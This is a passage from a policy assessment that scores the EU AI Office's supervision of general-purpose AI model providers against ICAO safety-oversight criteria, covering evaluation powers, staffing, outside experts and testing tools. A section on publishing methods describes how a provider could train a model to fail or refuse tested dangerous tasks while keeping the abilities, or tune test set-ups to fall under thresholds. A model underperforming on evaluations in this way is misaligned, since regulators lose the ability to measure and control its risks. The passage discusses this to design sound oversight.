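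CCIA Europe's most specific objection was to the Commission's power to have logging turned off during evaluations. Providers of models with systemic risk must keep those models secure, and companies use logs to detect intruders. Data protection and financial regulators may also require logs. The Commission has reason to want logging off, because a provider that could read the evaluators' questions could adjust the model to pass the next test. CCIA Europe suggested using controlled test environments where logging would continue.

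The Commission accepted some of these points. CCIA Europe had described a draft power to make providers "disable and remove" logging. Under the final text, the Commission can only make providers disable it, and only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Access must suit the evaluation's aims. Outside experts must maintain security protocols, and providers can raise concerns about an expert's independence. The Commission can also invite providers to propose methods for sharing data in real time.

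The regulation retains access to weights and employee-level access. It does not require the Commission to keep its own log while the provider's is off, although such a requirement would have answered much of the objection. A leak during an evaluation conducted while the provider's log is off could be difficult to trace.

Article 92 also leaves some legal doubt about access to model weights, because it mentions interfaces, "further appropriate technical means and tools" and source code, but not weights. The Commission's reading that weights are covered seems reasonable, since it is hard to examine a model thoroughly without them, but a provider could challenge it in court.

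### Penalties and investigations

Question 1.4 is satisfactory because Articles 93 and 101 allow the Commission to restrict a model, order its withdrawal from the market and fine its provider. The implementing regulation adds urgent interim measures, which can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. CCIA Europe argued that the Act allows such measures only against AI systems, not models, but the Commission kept them. Question 1.4 would be satisfactory even without these measures.

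Question 1.5 is scored not satisfactory. Providers must report serious incidents, but the Act does not create an investigator independent of the Commission. Such an investigator would need a basis in law, so its absence from the Act counts as a failure.

### What ICAO asks of the detailed rules

ICAO says regulations should be comprehensive, clear, consistent and up to date. They need legal wording, but companies and the authority's staff should be able to use them in their daily work. A state also needs a process for amending them in time, and should grant exemptions only for good, documented reasons.

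| Question | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 2.1 Are there binding detailed rules for each statutory duty? | Not satisfactory |
| 2.2 Are the rules clear and consistent? | Not satisfactory |
| 2.3 Is there a process for timely amendment? | Satisfactory |
| 2.4 Does the authority grant exemptions only on a documented risk assessment? | Not shown |
| 2.5 Does the authority record departures from international standards? | Not applicable |

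With four applicable questions, each verdict is worth 25 points. The low score for CE-2 is 25% and the high score is 50%.

### Where binding detail is missing

Some of the Act's duties come with binding detail. The table below compares them, using the text in Osborne Clarke's copy.

| Duty | Binding detail |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk | A two-week deadline and a description of what to include |
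| Keep technical documentation | Minimum contents in an annex |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Minimum contents in another annex |
| Publish a summary of training content | A template from the AI Office |
| Have a copyright policy | One specific requirement, to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs |
| Evaluate the model | "Standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which the Act does not name |
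| Assess and reduce systemic risks | None |
| Report serious incidents | A definition, but no deadline in days |
| Protect the model against cyberattack | An "adequate level" of protection |

The law gives less detail on the duties that bear most directly on safety than on those that produce paperwork. Providers of the most advanced models have to look to the Code of Practice for that missing detail, so the answer to question 2.1 depends on whether a voluntary code can count as a regulation.

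### Whether the Code of Practice is a regulation

The Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, though others may sign it too. Its sixth commitment, for example, deals with the cybersecurity measures that the Act leaves undefined. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes the Code as detailing how to implement the Act's obligations. Under CE-2, this is the job of regulations.

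The Code also affects companies that have not signed it, including Meta, which Lawfare calls the most prominent of them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these providers must report their own measures and show that they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, the Commission mainly checks whether they follow the Code.

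ICAO's own advice also supports counting the Code. For airlines, ICAO recommends a framework of rules that lets each company write its own instructions, and warns that regulating every operational detail may not be feasible or desirable. Methods for testing AI models change quickly, so a binding test procedure could soon be out of date, and the duties behind the Code are binding in any case.

There are several reasons not to count the Code. A provider can sign only some chapters and can withdraw its signature at any time. When the AI Office updates the Code, it has to invite signatories to sign again. The Office also told early signatories that they would not necessarily be in breach if they needed time to carry out all their commitments. ICAO, by contrast, says that compliance with a state's regulatory requirements is obligatory. A signatory that ignored one of the Code's measures would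 not automatically have broken the law, because the Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act.

The omnibus strengthens the case against counting the Code. The original Act allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. It was never clear how much this would have changed for a company that had not signed. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council removed the approval power, explaining that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not give providers a presumption of conformity. The Commission therefore does not have to presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act.

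The Code is best understood as detailed official guidance, so question 2.1 is not satisfactory. Readers who disagree can add 25 points to both CE-2 scores. The Code is still valuable evidence for CE-5, which covers guidance to industry.

A European harmonised standard could eventually take over part of the Code's role. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one does get a presumption of conformity for the duties it covers. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 117* reproduces the legislators' description of codes as a "central tool" for compliance, but the Act lets providers rely on them only until a harmonised standard is available. Even a standard would be optional, since a provider could still try to prove compliance another way.

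### Whether the rules are clear

The rules for proceedings are precise. A provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages, and the Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. The draft had allowed 14 days for the answer, which CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) had pointed out to providers. The increase to 21 days is an improvement, although CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks.

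The texts contain small errors elsewhere. A recital of the omnibus cites Article 54(2) as a basis for relying on codes, but that paragraph is about providers' representatives in the EU, so the legislators presumably meant Article 55(2). The implementing regulation's rule on dismissing an expert after a provider's objection cites the wrong paragraph. The Act still refers to an "approved" code, though the legislators have removed the procedure for approving one.

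Question 2.2 is not satisfactory, because a provider cannot tell from the rules whether it has to report some incidents during testing, and these are among the events the AI Office would most want to know about. The Commission might have a firm view on this, but ICAO wants regulations that companies can understand and use. The few wrong references are less serious and would not be enough to fail a supervisor.

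### Amendments and exemptions

The EU's procedures for changing the rules are public, and the legislators and the Commission have both used them. The Commission consulted on its draft implementing regulation from 12 March to 9 April 2026, revised it and adopted the final version on 20 July. The omnibus took about eight months from the Commission's proposal to adoption.

The omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal only nine days before the high-risk rules it postponed would have taken effect. The implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the Commission gained the power to evaluate models.

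Routine updates are less assured. The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years, which is a long time in this field. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the computation threshold "when necessary" but sets no timetable. Question 2.3 is still satisfactory because the EU has a process that can keep the rules up to date, which is what ICAO asks for. An auditor with access to the Commission's files would want to know who decides when the threshold needs to change.

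ICAO says that a company seeking an exemption because it cannot fully comply should produce a safety risk assessment. The authority should review the assessment, attach conditions where appropriate and publish the outcome. ICAO adds that exemptions should not be used to avoid an unpopular requirement.

The closest equivalent for AI applies to models that reach the computation threshold. A provider can argue that such a model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject the arguments if it does not find them sufficiently substantiated. This resembles ICAO's procedure in that the company makes the case and the authority judges it.

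The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not its reasons for leaving a model off. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the list whether the Commission has accepted any argument for excluding a model, or on what evidence, so Question 2.4 is not shown. The open-source exemption and the extra time for older models do not affect this verdict, because the legislators wrote both into the law and the Commission does not grant them case by case.

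### Departures from international standards

When a state notifies ICAO that its rules differ from an international standard, ICAO's Council has to inform all the other states. If the rules are less strict than the standard, airlines and crew with that state's certificates need permission from each foreign state they want to fly to.

The EU has no international AI standards to depart from and no body to notify of departures. The Act requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it helps to draw up codes, but states have not promised to meet these as they would standards. Question 2.5 is therefore not applicable, and would apply only if governments agreed on such standards.

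## Organisation, money and technical staff (CE-3 and CE-4)

CE-3 (state system and functions) covers whether an authority has enough staff, money and independence from the industry. CE-4 (qualified technical personnel) covers whether its technical staff are suitably qualified and trained. An authority can do well on one and badly on the other. One with 200 lawyers and no engineers, for example, would be large but unable to test a model.

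### What ICAO asks of the organisation

ICAO does not prescribe a single structure, because aviation industries vary in size between states. Its general requirements for every authority lead to five questions.

| Question | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 3.1 Does the authority have stated safety functions and objectives? | Satisfactory |
| 3.2 Does it have enough staff and money? | Not satisfactory |
| 3.3 Does it have a documented method for working out its staffing needs? | Not shown |
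| 3.4 Is oversight separate from industry promotion and protected from conflicts of interest? | Not satisfactory |
| 3.5 Do pay and conditions attract and keep specialists? | Not satisfactory |

The low score for CE-3 is 20% and the high score is 40%.

Question 3.1 is the easiest. The European Commission's website lists the Office's tasks, which include developing ways to evaluate models, classifying models with systemic risk, investigating possible infringements and asking providers to correct them. The stated aim is to guarantee people's health, safety and fundamental rights. ICAO also wants clear boundaries where several authorities share oversight. National authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor enforce some of the Act's rules on AI systems, but only the Commission, through the AI Office, supervises providers of general-purpose models.

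### How many people supervise the providers

The Commission has repeatedly taken longer to staff the Office than it planned. At the start of 2024 it expected to need about 100 people, 20 of them transferred from elsewhere in the Commission, according to Euronews (2024). It told member states not to count on additional money in the EU's budget for 2021 to 2027. By May it planned to have more than 140 staff when the Office began work in June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). But in December, in *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) counted only about 85, around 30 of them working on the AI Act. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has long pressed for a larger Office.

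In autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought the total to about 160, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, put it at just over 140 in a 2026 answer to a parliamentary question. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that more than 40 of them worked in the AI Safety unit.

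Of the Office's six units, the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit matter most for this assessment. They had 71 people between them at the end of July 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. A few days earlier, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, had reported 36 people in the safety unit, which evaluates advanced models. If both numbers are right, the compliance unit had about 35. Virkkunen's figure for the safety unit is slightly higher than Stan's, perhaps because she counted temporary staff differently. On any of these figures, about half of the Office's staff work outside the two units.

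McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the EU was adding 38 people to the Office to monitor AI companies. Politis says that about 40 more contract posts will open in the two units during 2027. These are probably the same posts, so it would be wrong to add them to the 71 when judging the Office in December 2026. Uuk (2026) cites in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* a late September *New York Times* article that put the safety unit at about 40 people, which suggests that it had grown little since the summer.

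Budget figures are harder to find. Transformer quotes an estimate of €46.5 million from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, and compares it with the £100 million the UK's AI Security Institute initially received. The two sums may cover different periods. The UK institute, which had about 250 staff in August 2025, tests models but has no law to enforce. The comparison therefore shows that a European government was willing to spend more on similar expertise, but it doesn't show how much supervision should cost.

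### The work that the omnibus added

The AI omnibus gave the Office more to do while it was still recruiting. The Office now supervises AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT belongs to both groups because OpenAI makes the chatbot and its model, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine.

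Supervising systems is a different job from supervising models. A provider of an advanced model has to assess the risk of large-scale harm, whereas a chatbot has to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people who have not consented. Anyone can complain to the Office about the systems it supervises. The Commission has had to draft a second set of procedural rules for these cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) commented on the draft in November.

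The European Commission's omnibus proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), estimates that the new tasks need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, and that the Commission could find 15 of them by redeploying people. That leaves 38, the number McNeil reported. However, the Office did not need all 53 in 2026, because the postponed rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply and the proposed EU "sandbox", a supervised setting in which companies can test AI systems, would not start until 2028.

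Strictly speaking, this work is outside the assessment, which concerns providers of models. It still affects the result, because the Commission is recruiting for the two units that also supervise models, and staff who handle complaints about chatbots have less time to supervise models.

### How many people the work needs

The best-known estimate comes from the think tank Pour Demain. According to Lawfare, Pour Demain's report found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In September, AI Founders' Czech news item *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reported that eight think tanks and dozens of experts had asked for the same number in an open letter. Voss has argued for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units.

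Lawfare gives Pour Demain's figure without the calculation behind it. A separate calculation can show which assumptions would lead to a number like 160. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the Code of Practice. Counting Meta and others that had not signed, there might be 30 providers. Suppose ten of them make models with systemic risk and each releases two such models a year. The workloads below, in person-weeks (one person working for one week), are also assumptions.

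| Task | Number a year | Person-weeks each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a provider's documents | 30 | 4 | 120 |
| Review the risk assessment of a new model | 20 | 12 | 240 |
| Stay in contact with a provider of models with systemic risk and follow up incidents | 10 | 26 | 260 |
| Carry out a formal investigation | 2 | 150 | 300 |
| Evaluate a model in depth | 10 | 60 | 600 |
| All tasks | | | 1,520 |

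If each person works 40 weeks a year after holidays and training, these 1,520 person-weeks of tasks need 38 people (1,520 ÷ 40). Staff also have to build tests, write guidance and manage one another. If that takes a third of their time, the number rises to 57 (38 ÷ ⅔).

The result depends heavily on the last task, the in-depth evaluations. An evaluation of 60 person-weeks means six people working for ten weeks, which may be too little for a model that could pose several kinds of risk. The next table varies the number and length of the evaluations and keeps everything else the same. It then adds either half or all of the Commission's 53 posts for the omnibus. Half is a guess at how much of that work had already begun in late 2026.

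| | Few evaluations | Middle case | Many long evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations a year | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Person-weeks for each evaluation | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Staff needed for models alone | 46 | 57 | 125 |
| Staff needed with half of the omnibus work | 72 | 84 | 151 |
| Staff needed with all of it | 99 | 110 | 178 |

On modest assumptions, the two units' 71 people could supervise models if they had nothing else to do. With half of the omnibus work added, the units are just short of staff in the first case and 13 people short in the middle one. They also have less time for models than a headcount of 71 suggests. When the Commission proposed the omnibus, it was preparing a dozen further sets of guidelines on other parts of the Act, and the compliance unit presumably has to write many of them.

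The new posts would bring the units to about 111 people in 2027, close to the 110 needed in the middle case. That match is a coincidence and doesn't prove that the Commission's plans are right. Pour Demain's figure of 160 would be necessary for models alone only if the Office evaluated all 20 new models each year and spent about 167 person-weeks on each. That seems a lot for 2026, but it could be reasonable by 2030 if there are more providers or the models are much more dangerous.

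Question 3.2 is not satisfactory, mainly because of the Commission's own estimate, which the calculation supports. The Commission concluded in 2025 that the extra work needed 38 new posts, but the work started in August 2026 and the posts become available during 2027. The *New York Times* article that Uuk summarises also found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement. Meanwhile, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. If the Commission fills the new posts quickly, this verdict could change within a year.

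The Act does not oblige the Commission to evaluate any particular number of models, so almost any level of staffing can look adequate if the Office does fewer evaluations. A documented method for calculating staffing needs would make such a reduction visible. ICAO expects the method to reflect the size and complexity of the industry and to cover every technical discipline that oversight requires. The omnibus proposal refers to a detailed financial statement, so the Commission costed the tasks that the omnibus transferred. It may have a similar method for the rest of the Office's work and keep it internal, so question 3.3 is scored "not shown".

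### Promotion and supervision in one office

ICAO's rules on separating the regulator from the service provider are mainly for states that run their own airports or air traffic control. The two should not report to the same senior managers unless the state can demonstrate "robust checks and balances" between them. The Commission does not sell AI models, so it does not literally break this rule. But the rule is meant to keep inspectors from answering to people who have a reason to go easy on a company, and that purpose also applies to the AI Office.

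The units that supervise providers share an Office with units that promote AI. The Commission's list of the Office's initiatives includes a strategy to speed up AI adoption and a programme that supports new applications in 14 industrial sectors and the public sector. All six units belong to the same directorate-general. A European developer could receive support from one unit while another investigated it.

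The Commission's leaders face the same conflict of aims. The *New York Times* article reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and her commissioners had not decided whether to step up regulation, because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm. This policy question need not affect individual cases, but it could, because the Commission also takes the formal enforcement decisions.

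However, the Commission has long combined economic policy with enforcement, and it has still acted against large companies. In one week of July 2026 the EU fined technology companies billions of euros, according to McNeil. The Commission also opened proceedings against X within months of its rules for very large online platforms taking effect in 2023. These cases make it less likely that the AI Office's position will protect American companies. They are weaker evidence about how it would treat a European developer that the Commission wants to succeed.

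Question 3.4 is not satisfactory, because the structure combines the two tasks and the Commission's description of the Office mentions no safeguards between them. This verdict does not imply that any official has a personal conflict of interest; general EU staff rules already cover such conflicts. Moving the two supervisory units into a separate directorate with its own budget would do much to meet ICAO's test.

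### Pay and recruitment

ICAO says that conditions for inspectors should be competitive with those in the industry. The AI Office does badly by this test. Transformer found that the Office's job advertisements offered salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000, and EU staff also pay low taxes. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said the Office's salaries were good by most standards but could not compete for people with AI expertise.

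No public authority could match those companies, and it would be unreasonable to fail the Office for that alone. But a comparison with the UK's institute suggests that the Commission causes some of the Office's hiring problems itself. The institute can pay more than normal civil service rates and says it can employ people of nearly all nationalities in many technical roles. The Commission has rigid pay scales, hires only EU citizens and faces informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Its hiring procedures take months, during which some candidates accept other jobs. At least two members of the Office moved to the UK institute in 2025.

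Hiring can be slow. Applications for the post of Lead Scientific Adviser closed in December 2024. The European Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, at the end of July 2026, about 19 months later and just before its enforcement powers took effect. The safety unit still had no head in autumn 2025, more than a year after the Office opened.

The Office has nevertheless attracted good people. Early recruits to the safety unit came from the University of Oxford, Google and the UK institute. The number of staff working on the Act has roughly doubled since Voss counted 30 in late 2024. Question 3.5 is still not satisfactory because of the pay gap, the slow procedures and the long vacancies, and because the Office had to begin enforcement before it had filled the posts it needed.

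### What ICAO asks of technical staff

For CE-4, ICAO looks at the qualifications of new staff and the training the authority then gives them. It wants a training policy signed by senior managers, a training programme for each technical post and a training plan for each person. New inspectors should first observe, then work under supervision, and take on tasks alone only after being assessed. The authority should record every stage.

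| Question | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 4.1 Does the authority set minimum qualifications for each technical post? | Not shown |
| 4.2 Does it have a training programme, with a plan for each person? | Not shown |
| 4.3 Does it assess staff before they act alone? | Not shown |
| 4.4 Does it keep training records? | Not shown |
| 4.5 Does the team match the expertise of the companies it oversees? | Not shown |

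The low score for CE-4 is therefore 0% and the high score is 100%, and neither figure is evidence of the quality of the AI Office's staff.

The Commission comes closest to meeting the first. It advertises posts publicly and normally states what a candidate needs. But ICAO's requirement covers everyone who does the work, however they were recruited, and the Commission planned to fill some of the omnibus posts by moving existing staff. It does not appear to have published a minimum standard for the person who leads a model evaluation, for example. Such a standard could exist in an internal document, so question 4.1 is not shown.

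The next three questions concern files that few authorities publish. Training records contain personal information, so the Commission has good reason to keep them private. It could publish the training policy without naming anyone, which would help answer question 4.2.

On-the-job training must be especially difficult for the AI Office. ICAO expects experienced senior staff to provide it. At an aviation authority, a new inspector can accompany a colleague who has inspected dozens of airlines, but nobody at the AI Office could use the power to evaluate models before August 2026. Staff could have practised on freely available models or learned from the UK institute, but there is no public information on whether they did.

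### Whether the team can match the companies

ICAO expects an inspection team as a whole, though not each inspector, to be as knowledgeable and experienced in the relevant areas as the organisation it inspects. This is a demanding standard for AI, since a developer's staff may have worked on a model for months before the Office sees it.

Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity expertise helps in judging whether a provider protects its models from theft and whether a model could help hackers. Other systemic risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, require other expertise. Abate's research on the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems is relevant to loss of control, but an outsider cannot tell who in the unit would judge a provider's assessment of biological risk.

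The *New York Times* article described enforcement know-how as still being built. That is plausible for a young authority but too general to show that the team lacks a particular skill. Headcounts and a few well-known names do not prove that the team is strong enough either, so question 4.5 is not shown.

### Whether outside experts can fill the gap

The Commission can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts as well as its own staff. The panel first met in summer 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is its chair and Nicolas Moës its vice-chair, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape* says that members serve for two years and that their fields include frontier AI development, technical auditing and the effects of AI on society. The panel can also alert the Office to systemic risks.

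The panel's 60 experts are advisers, so they add less capacity to a unit of about 40 than their number suggests. If each gave the Office ten working days a year, the total would be 120 person-weeks, the equivalent of three full-time staff. National authorities can also ask for the panel's support, according to the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), so the experts have to share their time. The panel can help with difficult scientific judgements, but it cannot read every provider's documents.

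Paid outside experts could make a larger difference. If they carried out all ten evaluations in the middle case above, the Office would need 61 people instead of 84 with half of the omnibus work, and 88 instead of 110 with all of it. The Office would also need some time to choose the experts and check their work.

ICAO allows an authority that cannot employ every specialist to keep a small core of competent, experienced staff and bring in outside specialists. The authority remains responsible for the result, and ICAO sets conditions for using external specialists to evaluate applicants for a certificate. The table compares these conditions with Articles 3 and 4 of the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026, which cover the experts who evaluate models on the Commission's behalf.

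| ICAO's condition | What Articles 3 and 4 provide |
|---|---|
| Verify the specialist's competence | The Commission sets selection criteria in a public call. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or use a procurement procedure. |
| Check for conflicts of interest | Experts declare their interests. The Commission considers shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. |
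| Approve the specialist's working methods | No requirement |
| Define what the specialist must deliver and validate the results | No requirement |
| Keep the records | Experts must keep the sensitive information they receive available to the Commission. |

The Commission can put the missing conditions into each contract, and a careful official would do so. ICAO says that contracts of this kind must be explicit. But the regulation does not guarantee that the contracts will include these conditions, and outsiders will not usually see the contracts.

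The independence rules are flexible. The Commission must take an expert's recent contracts into account, but the regulation does not say that a contract disqualifies the expert. Someone who tested a model for one provider six months ago could still evaluate a rival's. Some flexibility is probably unavoidable because, as Lawfare points out, few evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and many of them probably gained their experience working with providers. The Commission must also consider whether it has appointed the same expert before. This guards against experts becoming too close to the Commission, but it further reduces the number available.

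The two articles don't regulate what experts do after their appointment ends, apart from their continuing duty of confidentiality, so an evaluator could take a job with the provider soon after finishing the evaluation. The same regulation is stricter with the outside lawyers and technical experts whom a provider hires to read the Commission's file. They must tell the Commission if they go to work for the provider or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation. Extending that rule to evaluators would be a simple improvement.

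Outside experts do not change the verdict on question 3.2. They can do much of the testing, but much of the omnibus work is handling complaints and checking systems. The Office also needs staff who know enough to notice when an expert has chosen the wrong test or overlooked a result. Contracting out evaluations therefore makes the quality of the Office's own technical staff more important, and less is public about that than about any other part of CE-4.

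## Guidance, tools and safety warnings (CE-5)

CE-5 (technical guidance, tools and provision of safety-critical information) serves both the authority's own inspectors and the industry. It includes the fast distribution of safety-critical information, such as airworthiness directives and notices that warn pilots of hazards. This part is easy to miss because ICAO's manual gives it a single paragraph.

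| Question | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 5.1 Is there an internal procedures manual for assessing providers? | Not shown |
| 5.2 Are there checklists or templates for judging a provider's safety framework or model report? | Not shown |
| 5.3 Does the authority have the tools and secure facilities to test models? | Not shown |
| 5.4 Is the guidance to industry full and current? | Satisfactory |
| 5.5 Can the authority quickly warn other providers and authorities of a dangerous flaw? | Not satisfactory |

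The low score for CE-5 is 20% and the high score is 80%.

### What belongs in an inspector's manual

ICAO calls for written procedures so that staff know how to do each task and managers can make sure everyone does it the same way. A state can start from another state's manual but has to adapt it to its own law and organisation. The procedure for each task should specify who does what, how, when and in coordination with whom. The table compares these requirements with the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 and Article 92 of the Act, the main public rules on evaluating a model.

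| Part of the procedure | What ICAO expects | What the public rules settle |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The post responsible for each task, and who decides and signs | The Commission decides, but the rules name no posts |
| What | Each step, its expected result and any template | What a decision requesting access must specify, but no format for the evaluation's result |
| How | The method, the documents to review and the records to keep | The kinds of access, but no method for judging what evaluators find |
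| When | A deadline for each step and, for repeated checks, the longest interval between them | A time limit for the provider to give access, but none for finishing the evaluation |
| In coordination with whom | Any outside bodies that take part | The AI Board and any independent experts |

The regulation sets out what the Commission may require of providers and is not meant to be a manual. An official could follow every article without learning how to recognise a poor risk assessment. The Code of Practice does not cover this either. In 2025 the European Commission said that the Code should not describe how the Office will enforce the Act, and that other documents could do so.

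Question 5.1 is not shown. The European Commission says it has set up the "structures and competencies" needed to use its enforcement powers, but this is too general to show that written procedures exist. The Office may well have an internal manual.

The evidence of standard forms is slightly stronger. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports that the first formal requests for information included additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The Office therefore probably has standard sets of questions, though a questionnaire does not specify which answers are good enough. The European Commission's tender notice *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* calls for contractors to write a reference procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments. Those contracts run for about three years from early 2026, and it is not public whether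 the templates are ready. Question 5.2 is also not shown.

### A checklist item for cyber risk

ICAO suggests that guidance on a checklist item should cover what to verify, which method to use, what results to obtain and how to file them. For example, if an official checking the duty to assess the risk of cyber offence only looked for a section on cyber risk in the provider's report, almost any report would pass.

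The item below is more demanding. It is an invented example in ICAO's form, and neither ICAO nor the Commission uses it.

**Before release, did the provider measure how well the model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities when its safeguards are off?**

| Part of the item | Guidance for the evaluator |
|---|---|
| What to verify | The provider tested the version that it planned to release, gave it suitable tools and enough time, and removed the safeguards that make it refuse. |
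| Method | Read the test report and the raw logs. Then run the model on 20 of the Commission's private tasks, matched in difficulty to the provider's. |
| Results to obtain | A copy of the test protocol, the success rates with and without safeguards, the date of the test and the Office's own success rate. |
| Filing | Keep the completed item and the logs in the provider's file under the exact model version. Store the private tasks separately. |

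The accompanying procedure would specify who runs the test, who checks it and which manager signs the result. It would also set a deadline and specify when to consult ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The evaluator also needs a rule for comparing the two success rates. Suppose the provider reports that the model solved 30% of its tasks. The model should then solve about six of the Commission's 20, but the number will vary by chance. If 30% is the true rate and each task is independent, the probability of ten or more successes is:

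**P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(20−k), for k = 10 to 20, or about 5%**

The manual could therefore require evaluators to ask for an explanation if the model solves 10 or more. Without a rule, one evaluator might question 8 successes while another accepts 12.

Twenty tasks are also too few to detect a moderate understatement. If the true rate is 40%, the model will still solve fewer than ten tasks about three times out of four. A longer test would catch more such cases but take more staff time, so managers should set the test's length in advance and use the same length for every provider.

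### Whether publishing the methods would help companies cheat

A company that knows how the Office will test its model can prepare for the test. It benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, so it could train the model to fail or refuse the tested tasks while leaving similar abilities intact. Published tasks can also end up in training data by accident, which makes later results hard to interpret. The Commission has allowed for these problems by asking its contractors for new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission".

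These are good reasons to keep the tasks secret, but they do not apply to most of a checklist. A provider that read the item above would learn that it has to test the model with safeguards off and keep the logs, and doing so is the easiest way to satisfy the item.

Score thresholds are a harder case. If a provider knew that a success rate of 50% would trigger stricter safeguards, it would have a reason to look for a test set-up that gave 49%. But a provider also needs some notice of when it must do more. The Office could publish the level of ability that concerns it, such as attacking a well-defended company network without help, and keep the exact scoring private.

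Consistency is a stronger reason to have a manual than to publish it, because evaluators can treat companies alike by following an unpublished one. Publishing the manual would let companies, courts and the public check that evaluators followed it. This is particularly valuable because the Office promotes the industry it supervises and relies on outside experts for some of the testing.

ICAO publishes its audit questions, so states can prepare, but they must still produce evidence. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes an article on how much testing is proportionate, written by staff of the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They propose that an evaluation should reveal enough about a specific risk, that it should be the least burdensome way to learn as much, and that the information should justify the burden. They wrote in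 a personal capacity, so the Office does not have to apply these criteria.

On balance, the Commission should publish its procedures and checklists but keep its tasks and exact scoring private. This would reveal little that helps companies cheat.

### Tools and facilities for testing models

The Commission is buying many of its testing tools from outside. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reports a €9.08 million tender divided into six lots. Five cover different kinds of risk, and the sixth is for software, cloud support and methods for testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps.

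The LessWrong post *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists €2 million for cyber offence, €1.8 million each for loss of control and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and €1.2 million for harmful manipulation. The remaining €2.28 million covers "sociotechnical" risks and the agent-testing lot.

For each kind of risk, the contractors hold workshops with the Office to work out how harm could occur and which thresholds matter. They then build private tests and fit existing public ones into the same framework. The Office can also order more complex work, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

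At least two of the contracts began several months before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, announced in February that it would lead the three-year CBRN project with two partners and three subcontractors (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). Technopolis Group, a consultancy, started work on sociotechnical risks in January and will continue until the end of 2028. Its tasks include a "technical compliance toolkit". The first tools may already be in use, but outsiders would not necessarily know because the Commission wants to keep them private.

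The budgets are modest. The CBRN contract is worth €1.8 million over three years, or €600,000 a year. Assuming a specialist costs €150,000 a year including overheads, that pays for four full-time people across six organisations. They could build and maintain a set of tests, but probably could not run a large study with human participants for every new model.

The Office also has some testing experience. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), it was one of three members of an international network of AI safety institutes that ran the cybersecurity tests on agents in a joint exercise. This shows that its staff could run such tests by mid-2025, but not that the Office has a secure place to examine the most dangerous models.

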